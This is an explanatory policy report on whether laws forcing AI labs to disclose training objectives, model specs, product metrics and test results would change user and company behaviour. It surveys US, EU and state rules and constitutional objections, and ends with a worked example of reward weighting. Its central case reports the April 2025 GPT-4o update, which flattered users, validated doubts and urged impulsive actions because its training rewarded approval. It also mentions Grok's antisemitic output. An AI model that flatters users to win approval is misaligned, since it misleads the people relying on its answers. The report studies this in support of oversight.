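# Would Mandatory Disclosure of AI Optimization Targets Change What Users and Labs Do?

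## What labs would disclose and how disclosure is meant to change behavior

Mandatory disclosure of optimization targets is a proposed form of AI regulation that would require companies that build AI models to publish what they train the models to achieve and how they intend them to behave. An optimization target is whatever a company's training process rewards or its managers tell a product team to increase. Supporters expect people to choose AI products differently once they know the targets, and companies to build the products differently once the targets are public.

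A company whose chatbot answers millions of people's questions about health, money and homework could train it to give accurate answers, to give answers that users approve of, or to keep users talking longer. Users can hardly tell which from a conversation, because a confident wrong answer reads much like a confident right one. If a law made the company disclose the target, users who learned that the training rewards approval might take the chatbot's praise less seriously or switch to a rival, and the company might drop the target to avoid disclosing it. It is also possible that almost nobody would read the disclosure, and that the company would keep training the model the same way under a better-sounding description.

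Groups with little else in common have proposed this kind of disclosure. In *AI Transparency*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, calls on Congress to make the largest developers publish their "training objectives, intended values, and behavioral targets". The institute believes that government should not choose a model's political slant, but that the public should be able to see what the company chose. In *Make The Prompt Public*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of advanced AI, asks companies to release the documents that set out the values they try to instill, and asks government to consider requiring it. The group worries that a company could otherwise secretly build something sinister into a model.

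### How a chatbot gets its behavior

A chatbot starts as a neural network that a company pretrains on an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the internet. Pretraining adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The pretrained network can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Slants in the text also tend to carry over into the network, which is why the America First Policy Institute lists the choice of training data among the things that can bias a model.

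OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain account of how the company trains a model after pretraining. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, the company's system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from people, who compare two answers or click a thumbs-up, and from software, such as a program that checks a math answer or a second AI model that predicts what human raters would prefer.

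Each source of scores is a reward signal. For its own signals, OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules, and whether users like them. Training increases a weighted combination of the scores, called the training objective. The weights matter as much as the list, because two companies could reward the same five things but weight them differently and end up with quite different chatbots.

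After training, a company can still steer a model with a system prompt, which is text that it places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. A system prompt can set the tone, restrict topics or describe the tools the model can use. Changing it takes hours and no retraining, which makes it useful for quick fixes but also easy to get wrong. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recounts that in July 2025 an unauthorized change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

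### Four things a rule could reveal

People who argue about disclosing "the target" can mean different things by it. One is the training objective, the quantity just described, which exists as numbers and code.

A behavioral target states in words how a company wants its model to behave, for example that it should not flatter people. A document that collects these targets is called a model spec, or a system specification in some bills. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its model Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it covers the behavior the company wants but not the training method. OpenAI usually writes it to describe how its models should behave up to three months in the future.

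A product metric is a number that a product team tries to raise, such as how many people come back each week. A company need not use it in training. It can instead train several candidate models, test each on a sample of users, and release the one with the best number.

Measured behavior is what the model does in tests or in use. Publishing it is outcome disclosure, as opposed to disclosure of intentions. Companies already publish some of it in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that they release with a new model. Tests that compare the model's behavior with its own model spec measure spec adherence.

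The four can differ widely, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025. On Friday, April 25, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) had written in the Model Spec then in force that the model should be useful to people and should not flatter them or take their side by default. The updated model flattered people anyway. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By OpenAI's own account, it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday.

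The update changed the training objective by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The product metric also favored the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In trials, users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it was too eager to please, but managers released it anyway.

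As for measured behavior, the tests before release had generally looked good, because none of those that governed the launch tracked flattery.

So a rule that covered only the behavioral target would have given the public a sincere statement against flattery on the day OpenAI released the flattering model. A list of reward signals would have been closer to the cause, but readers would have had to predict the effect of the new weights, which OpenAI got wrong even with all the numbers. Published test results would have been reassuring but irrelevant. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' specifications, treats the episode as a reason for outside audits.

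The product metric is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, and that it tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns because they show that the product is useful. A critic can read the same return rate as a sign of dependence. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also publicly commits to optimizing the model's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time that does the user no good. A company could keep that promise about responses while its staff pursue the growth goal, so disclosing one would not reveal the other.

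Any of these gaps can arise without bad faith. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, and it gives mostly technical reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation that users create, and a model may give the right answers in training situations for reasons that lead to wrong answers in new ones.

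### Targeted transparency and the action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil coined the term "targeted transparency" in *Full Disclosure* (2007) for rules that make organizations publish specified facts in order to change particular behavior. They distinguish it from freedom-of-information laws, which treat openness as an end in itself, and from warnings such as those on cigarette packs, which give advice without the facts behind it. A targeted rule needs a specific purpose, a list of who must publish, a defined scope, a set format and channel, and some means of enforcement. The America First Policy Institute's proposal is fairly clear about who must publish and what. It relies on consumers to compare models but prescribes no common format for comparing their specifications.

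Fung and colleagues describe how such a rule is supposed to work as an action cycle that runs from the discloser to the user and back. One of their cases is the rollover ratings for new cars, which Congress required in 2000 after a series of deaths in sport utility vehicles that rolled over when their tires failed. Five stars meant a chance of 10 percent or less that the car would roll over in a single-vehicle crash, and one star meant 40 percent or more. The table compares the reasoning behind these ratings with the equivalent reasoning for a chatbot.

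| Step in the action cycle | Rollover ratings | A chatbot's optimization target |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice and understand the information | A buyer sees two stars on one model and four on another | A user learns that a chatbot's training rewards thumbs-up clicks |
| Users choose differently | The buyer takes the four-star car | The user switches, or asks elsewhere about serious matters |
| The discloser notices and understands why | The carmaker connects falling sales with the stars | The company connects lost users with the disclosure |
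| The discloser changes the product | Engineers make the car more stable | Engineers give the thumbs-up signal less weight |
| The harm shrinks | Fewer people die in rollovers | Fewer people act on flattery |

Users may leave a chatbot because of its price, its speed, a competitor's new release or bad press. If a company can't tell whether they left for one of these reasons or because of what it disclosed, it has no reason to change how it trains the model.

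Disclosure can also change behavior without doing any good. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a rule's effects from its effectiveness. In their example, if shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behavior without reducing heart disease. A chatbot rule could fail in the same way if users left a company that admitted to rewarding approval for one whose model flatters them more.

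Fung and colleagues draw their evidence from eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international. The American ones include the financial reporting that Congress imposed on public companies in the 1930s, nutrition labels, factory pollution reports, restaurant hygiene grades, published death rates for heart surgery, and the color-coded terrorism alerts of 2002. The international ones cover corporate accounting, genetically modified food, and outbreaks of infectious disease. They chose fairly mature policies with potentially important consequences that other researchers had already evaluated rigorously, and they examined eight of the American policies most closely. They acknowledge that the sample is not random and that their choice of cases introduces some bias.

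The comparison is also harder to apply to AI because none of the eighteen policies concerned software, and most required a record or measurement, such as pounds of a chemical released or grams of fat per serving, rather than a statement of what a company is trying to achieve. The closest is probably the American rule that makes large employers announce plant closings and mass layoffs in advance, but people can see whether a layoff happens.

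Third parties can do some of the users' work in this cycle. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, stress their role in making complex information usable, as when consumer groups rank airlines or environmental groups rank polluters. These groups can also take the information into politics, where one complaint to a legislator may have more effect than the loss of a few thousand customers. Some companies act before there is any outside pressure, such as the chemical firms Weil and colleagues describe, which cut their toxic pollution before the press and public had reacted to the figures.

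### The case for disclosure in five premises

Put in terms of AI, the argument that a disclosure rule would change what users and labs do rests on five premises.

1. **A company can state its target informatively.** The statement has to distinguish this model from others. "We train for helpfulness" would be true of every chatbot on the market. The AI Futures Project thinks it impractical for companies to publish the whole training process, or for outsiders to sort through it, and asks for the model spec instead. That assumes the spec holds most of what a reader needs.

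2. **Outsiders can tell whether the statement is true.** Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that published specs are likely to bring benefits only if the public has evidence that models follow them. Without it, people may trust models that ignore their specs and avoid models that keep to them.

3. **Users, or intermediaries acting for them, understand the disclosure and act on it.** In the America First Policy Institute's version, consumers "vote with their feet", and child-safety groups turn technical results into guidance for parents, much as they do with movie ratings. Acting on a disclosure can mean leaving, but it can also mean staying and relying on the chatbot less, or, as Chan suggests for parents, adding safeguards of one's own.

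4. **Disclosure does not make the discloser behave worse.** Most proposals leave this premise unspoken, perhaps because it seems too obvious to need saying. Yet a company that has openly declared an interest might feel freer to pursue it. A rule that covers some risks may also push trouble into the rest: hospitals that must report only certain aspects of patient safety, Weil and colleagues note, may let unreported risks grow.

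5. **Labs respond by changing the target and not only the wording.** Chan raises the possibility that developers faced with public criticism would edit the spec and leave the model as it was. Editing a document is far cheaper than retraining a model, and from outside the two can look alike for some time.

The argument that disclosure works through the consumer market depends on all five holding, at least to some degree. A small group of attentive, informed customers can be enough if the company fears losing them and cannot serve them a different model from everyone else's.

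### Routes that bypass ordinary users

Much of the case for disclosure holds even if the typical user never reads a model spec, because people with more time, more expertise or more power over the company would.

The America First Policy Institute's most developed example is the courts. If companies publish their safeguards, test results and incidents, someone who sues over a harm can show that the defendant did less than its competitors, and the risk of such suits gives every company a reason to invest in safety beforehand. The institute suggests that, for safety, this legal channel may matter more than consumer choice. Lawsuits also reveal facts that companies don't volunteer. The plaintiffs in a suit over the death of a sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT say it revealed that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and done nothing further. The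 institute argues that a standing duty to disclose could bring out such facts before anyone has to sue.

Regulators can work from documents that the public never sees. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving the EU's AI Office a description of intended behavior. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) lists the system prompt among the required contents of that description. Confidential submission eases the standing objection that disclosure gives trade secrets to competitors and useful hints to attackers, but users and journalists learn nothing from it directly.

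Professional buyers can bargain over contracts. Before signing, a government agency, or a company building a product on someone else's model, can ask for evidence that the model follows its spec, and Chan expects that some government clients will want proof that a model is objective and neutral. A single large contract may influence a developer more than many individual subscriptions, but perhaps only on the points the buyer cares about. A procurement office is unlikely to ask whether a companion chatbot encourages teenagers to stay up talking.

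A published spec also gives a company's own employees a definite standard for judging its products. The America First Policy Institute would protect employees who report violations and perhaps pay them a share of any penalty. The flattering GPT-4o update suggests that a spec alone may not have much influence on a company's decisions. OpenAI launched the update even though some staff objected and the published Model Spec supported their objections.

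A disclosure rule can also affect a company from within by making it find out things it did not know. Fung and colleagues observe that American pollution reporting made many firms measure and add up their toxic releases for the first time, and that these firms may change their practices because of what they learn as well as public pressure. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025. A duty to publish the result of such a test would have required the company to build one, even if no user ever looked at the result.

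## What current laws and proposals require, and the legal objections

As of December 2026, no American or European law in force requires an AI company to tell the public what behavior its training rewards. Existing laws cover training data, precautions against catastrophes, and documents that only a regulator sees. The most far-reaching proposal comes from a think tank, while the closest bill in Congress would let a company comply without publishing any behavioral target.

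### The America First Policy Institute's system specification

The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to require a system specification from the largest AI developers. The document would cover a model's training objectives, intended values and behavioral targets, the company's policies for answering different categories of content, the model's known limitations, and any changes after pretraining that shape its answers. Separately, developers would publish their plans for handling safety risks, reports of serious security incidents, and the methods and results of their tests, including tests for flattery, political neutrality and harm to children.

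The proposal leaves open how specific a company must be. Either "We train the model to give helpful, honest answers" or a list of reward signals with their weights might count as a statement of the training objective. Readers would have learned something about the GPT-4o update only from the list. The institute also names no penalty for a missing or false specification, though it presumably expects one, since it suggests paying whistleblowers a share of any sanctions. In the meantime, it wants the executive branch to encourage the same disclosures through government contracts.

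Its two mechanisms, consumer choice and litigation, depend on different parts of this package. Consumers who want to avoid a slanted model need the specification. The institute cites Google's Gemini, whose image generator drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024. Google apologized and replaced the model within three weeks. The company was responding to public anger, but people could see the problem in the pictures without any document. The institute replies that a slant in written answers about politics is much harder to spot.

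Litigation depends more on safety plans and test results, though a training objective could sometimes matter. If a company had admitted that it rewarded its chatbot for user approval, a plaintiff could argue that the company should have foreseen that the chatbot might agree with a suicidal user.

The institute also describes a specification that Meta had kept private. In August 2025 a whistleblower gave Reuters the 200-page internal document, which allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta removed the passages after journalists asked about them. If the law had required Meta to publish the document, the company might never have approved that wording. It might also have moved the wording to another document, so a rule would have to define a specification by its contents, whatever the company calls it.

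### The bill in Congress

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) on March 26, 2026. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules, which would apply 90 days later. The rules would cover a company whose model has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, consumers or civil rights. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

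Each company would post the information on its own website in a form that consumers can read, and the FTC would host machine-readable versions in one place. The information would include the sources and size of the training data, the model's intended purposes and foreseen risks, the computing power behind it, and its results on standard benchmarks. Companies would also have to explain how the model handles risky questions on twelve subjects, including medicine, elections and hiring. They could redact material for security reasons or to comply with federal law, but would have to identify and justify each redaction.

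The model spec appears in only one clause, which is weakly worded. A company must describe its efforts to align its model with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a similar federally approved standard, or a model specification that covers intended behavior and guardrails. Read literally, the "or" lets a company write about the risk framework without mentioning a spec. The FTC might interpret the clause more strictly, but it is not required to.

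The list does not include reward signals or their weights, and Beyer seems to want it that way. "We don't want them giving away their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math," he said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The bill's official title nevertheless refers to giving the public information about "algorithms".

Breaking the rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly violate such rules. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and that was still the latest action in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

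### European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of a training objective, though not to the public. It makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". A sentence about predicting text and following instructions might satisfy this requirement, but the AI Office could also read it as covering the reward signals.

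A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Measure 7.1 applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A signatory sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases such a model. The report covers the training method and specifies how the model should behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank competing principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt. If the company has already published the specification, a link is enough.

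Signatories publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information.

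### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order allows a slant that users ask for or can readily see, which gives vendors a reason to disclose any slant their models have. Vendors can do so through a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or similar documents, and the order directs the government to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

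The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. Agencies must at least obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more where they need it, including information about post-training and test results. The vendor gives these documents to the agency, and neither has to publish them. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product.

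### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. With each new model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The definition of catastrophic risk does not cover everyday flattery, so a company could train its chatbot to flatter people and still comply in full.

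New York and Illinois follow the same pattern, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From January 1, 2027, it will require companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois had approved a bill, S.B. 315, by June 2026. It requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional, so it may yield better evidence about the risks it covers.

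California's other law, AB 2013, concerns training data. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, with no exemption for small companies. It covers systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve topics that a developer's summary must address, such as where the data came from, when they were collected and whether they include copyrighted material. The summary must also explain how the data serve the system's intended purpose, which is the closest it comes to disclosing an optimization target. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, but the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

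The federal government may still override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace them with a light national framework. The CSIS comparison suggests that the disclosure laws have survived so far because the states that succeeded mostly wrote existing industry practice into law, while stricter bills failed. That also makes these laws less likely to reveal anything companies don't already publish.

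### Which of the four things each instrument reaches

The table shows who would receive each kind of information.

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Training objective | Behavioral target | Product metric | Measured behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute proposal | Public, detail unspecified | Public | No | Public |
| H.R. 8094, not enacted | No | Public, but avoidable | No | Public, on standard benchmarks |
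| EU AI Act and its code, in force | AI Office, on request | AI Office, from signatories | No | AI Office, with some public summaries |
| US procurement guidance, in effect | No, though agencies may ask about post-training | Purchasing agency, as one way to comply | No | Purchasing agency, as one way to comply |
| California SB 53, in force | No | Intended uses only | No | Public summaries on catastrophic risk |
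| California AB 2013, in force, under challenge | No | Intended purpose only | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, applies from January 2027 | No | No general duty | No | Catastrophic risk only |
| Illinois S.B. 315, approved by June 2026 | No | No general duty | No | Catastrophic risk only |

A 2022 Chinese regulation comes closer to public disclosure. It requires providers of recommendation algorithms to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms, and it defines these algorithms broadly enough to include some that generate content. But a provider can state a general purpose without disclosing the quantity its algorithm is trained to increase.

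No instrument in the table covers product metrics, although the flattering version of GPT-4o scored better on one such metric. The latest American proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would instead make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Compelled speech

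The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, and companies can invoke it against a duty to publish. The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. For commercial speech, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to directly advance a substantial interest. Courts are most lenient when a law requires purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, under the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*.

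xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. According to Popular AI, he treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Loring, 2026) describes the ruling as an application of *Zauderer*.

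The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California replied that the summaries are factual, help people compare systems and indicate where biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which supports relaxed judicial review of laws that promote accurate information about products. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remains in effect.

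On November 9, the same court ruled on two California climate laws, and its decision may be a better guide to how courts would treat mandatory disclosure of optimization targets. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California can, for now, require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It probably cannot require them to report emissions by suppliers and customers, or to publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. The court objected that the risk assessments required subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. Like Bernal's ruling, this was a preliminary decision about who is likely to win.

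By that reasoning, requiring a list of reward signals and weights looks fairly safe because the list is a fact about the company's own operations, like its fuel use. A requirement to disclose "intended values" is more open to challenge. In *AI Model Facts*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault cites an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation because it would have made them express views on intensely debated topics. The America First Policy Institute wants AI companies to publish their policies "across content categories", which seems very similar to what the blocked law required. The part of its specification that would best reveal a political slant may therefore be the hardest to defend in court.

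A defender could answer that a model spec describes how a product works, and that a company writes one for its own engineers regardless of the law. In the social media case, the court also objected to making companies recast their practices in categories the state had chosen. A law that only required companies to disclose their existing specs, in their own words, would avoid this problem but make companies harder to compare.

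Giving the information to a regulator instead of the public may not avoid a First Amendment objection in the United States. Perault notes that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to assessments of risks to children that companies would have given only to the government. Two other federal appeals courts were more lenient in 2022, letting Texas and Florida enforce most of their disclosure requirements for social media companies, including a duty to publish moderation standards.

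The appeal could affect more than training-data laws because xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to advertising that might deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a transaction. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), Sokhansanj warns that this reading would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act and many financial, environmental and health disclosures. If xAI won on narrower grounds, such as that AB 2013 is too vague about the detail it requires, legislators could still pass a more precise law about optimization targets.

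### Trade secrets

The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking property without compensation. Trade secrets can be property, and a court will ask whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep them confidential. Sokhansanj thinks AB 2013 is somewhat vulnerable to this claim because it covers models that companies released before the law existed. A rule that applied only to future models would give companies notice.

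xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could tip off rivals. Bernal accepted that datasets might qualify as trade secrets, but found that the company had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry instead of evidence about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group that supports the law, adds that xAI has itself complied without apparent harm to its business.

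Compliance may have been easy because the summaries contain so little detail. Sokhansanj calls the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". If California accepts disclosures like these, xAI's claim is considerably weaker, but only because the law requires very little.

In Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that requiring some disclosure of model specs would be among the least revealing demands on frontier labs, because they would not have to discuss their data. It would still help outsiders monitor what the labs aim for. Lambert also thinks specs could help assign responsibility. If people do harm by exploiting a behavior that the company intended, the company could reasonably bear more liability than if they had broken through its safeguards. He would start with transparency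 and auditing, and is not convinced that liability rules for specs are needed yet.

When he wrote, only OpenAI had released such a document. Anthropic has since published its constitution for Claude, which supports his view that companies can disclose intended behavior without giving up much. The Meta document suggests that companies sometimes also keep such documents secret to avoid embarrassment, but trade-secret law does not protect information just because it is embarrassing.

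Lambert's argument does not apply to the training objective, because the choice of reward signals, and especially their weights, comes from expensive experiments and could help a competitor copy a model's behavior. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. A similar exception in a rule on optimization targets would make the rule easier to defend in court, but companies would probably use it to withhold the numbers that distinguish one training objective from another. H.R. 8094 does not list trade secrets among its grounds for redaction, but such an exception is less necessary there because the bill does not require companies to disclose those numbers.

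### The burden on small firms

Perault also argues that disclosure rules favor large companies. Firms spend money checking every line because a wrong or incomplete statement can bring penalties. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a startup may have none. Different rules in each state would multiply the work. The cost is real, although Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in this argument because it invests in AI startups.

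Legislators have mostly responded to concerns about the burden on small companies by setting thresholds. The one in SB 53 exempts most startups from its main duties, and the America First Policy Institute's proposal would exempt them from the system specification. H.R. 8094 could still cover a small company with a powerful model, because one of its triggers is a model's performance at risky tasks, with no minimum size. The bill would give small and new businesses a template, meetings with a technical adviser and three months without penalties. A company that builds on someone else's model would link to the original disclosure and report only its significant changes. AB 2013 offers no such relief, so the objection about burden applies to it with more force.

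As an alternative, Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each base model with its release date, the date its training data ends, supported languages, the company's headquarters, a link to the terms of service and perhaps standard benchmark results. Almost any company could produce one, but users couldn't learn from it whether the training rewards accuracy or approval. Adding a sentence that names the main reward signals would cost little for a company that already knows them, though checking that the sentence stays true after every update would cost more.

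### When a published statement becomes enforceable

Even without a disclosure law, a company that publishes a false statement about its product takes a legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has long used this power against companies that break promises in their privacy policies.

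Deception cases are easiest when someone can measure the claim. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when testing had found 53% on general text. A model spec is harder to enforce. If the FTC had sued over the flattering version of GPT-4o because the published Model Spec opposed flattery, OpenAI could have replied that the document describes a goal, and that the company openly says its models fall short of it. The FTC would have had to show that users reasonably took the goal as a promise. It would have a much stronger case against a company that denied training for engagement while its internal documents showed a reward for longer conversations.

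This kind of law punishes false statements more readily than silence, so a cautious company has a reason to publish little and to phrase what it does publish as an aspiration. Under a mandate, companies could no longer say nothing, and if the mandate specified a level of detail, they would also have less room to be vague. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its safety framework, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

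Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that H.R. 8094 seemed to be more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. The America First Policy Institute, by contrast, considers litigation one of the main benefits of disclosure. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said in the same Bloomberg Government article that companies might be wary of rules written by the agency while it faces criticism for politicization. That worry would be stronger if the agency had to judge whether a company had described its model's political values truthfully.

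The FTC has begun to use its existing power on the largest labs. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, after Curi (2026) reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

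These demands show that the FTC can get internal documents and testimony without a new AI disclosure law, and could compare them with what a company has told the public. They do not show that either company made a false statement, because a subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding. They also do not show that the FTC regards a model spec as a promise to consumers. The demands reportedly cover incidents and safeguards, not reward signals.

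In an earlier inquiry, the FTC came closer to asking about optimization targets. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. That question covers product metrics that none of the instruments in the table cover, but the companies give their answers to the FTC, not to their users.

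## How much a stated target reveals about a model, and how it can be checked

Two of the five premises are that a company can state its target informatively and that outsiders can tell whether the statement is true. A short calculation shows how much a one-sentence statement leaves out.

### Why "we use user feedback" says so little

A company that trains a model on ratings wants the scores to rise, but it doesn't want the model to change beyond recognition. A model that can change freely tends to find strange text that scores well and helps nobody. The usual training objective is therefore the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

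objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the answer's score, or reward. E is the average over the prompts and answers in training. The model in training is π, and the model it started as is π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible answers differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts against the score.

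The reward is itself a weighted sum of signals:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose there are only two signals, accuracy and user approval, and their weights add up to one. A user asks about a flawed business plan. Answer A explains the flaw and scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on approval. Answer B is warmer and vaguer, and scores 0.6 on accuracy and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight w, A's total score is 0.8 − 0.3w and B's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so B scores higher when w is above one third.

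| Weight on approval | Reward for A | Reward for B | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | The accurate answer |
| 33⅓% | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | The pleasing answer |

A company at 20% and a company at 50% could both truthfully write "we use user feedback", even though training would push their models in opposite directions on this question.

The weights can also mislead unless the company discloses the scale used for each score. If it scored approval from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, B would win once approval's weight passed 1/21, or just under 5%. A company could then report that approval makes up "only 5%" of its reward while approval decided most close cases.

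The weight of the drift penalty, β, also affects how strongly the trained model favors the higher-scoring answer. In the model that maximizes the objective, each answer's probability is its probability in the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and approval has a weight of one half, which puts B ahead by 0.1. The trained model would choose B about 52% of the time with β at 1, 73% with β at 0.1, and more than 99% with β at 0.02.

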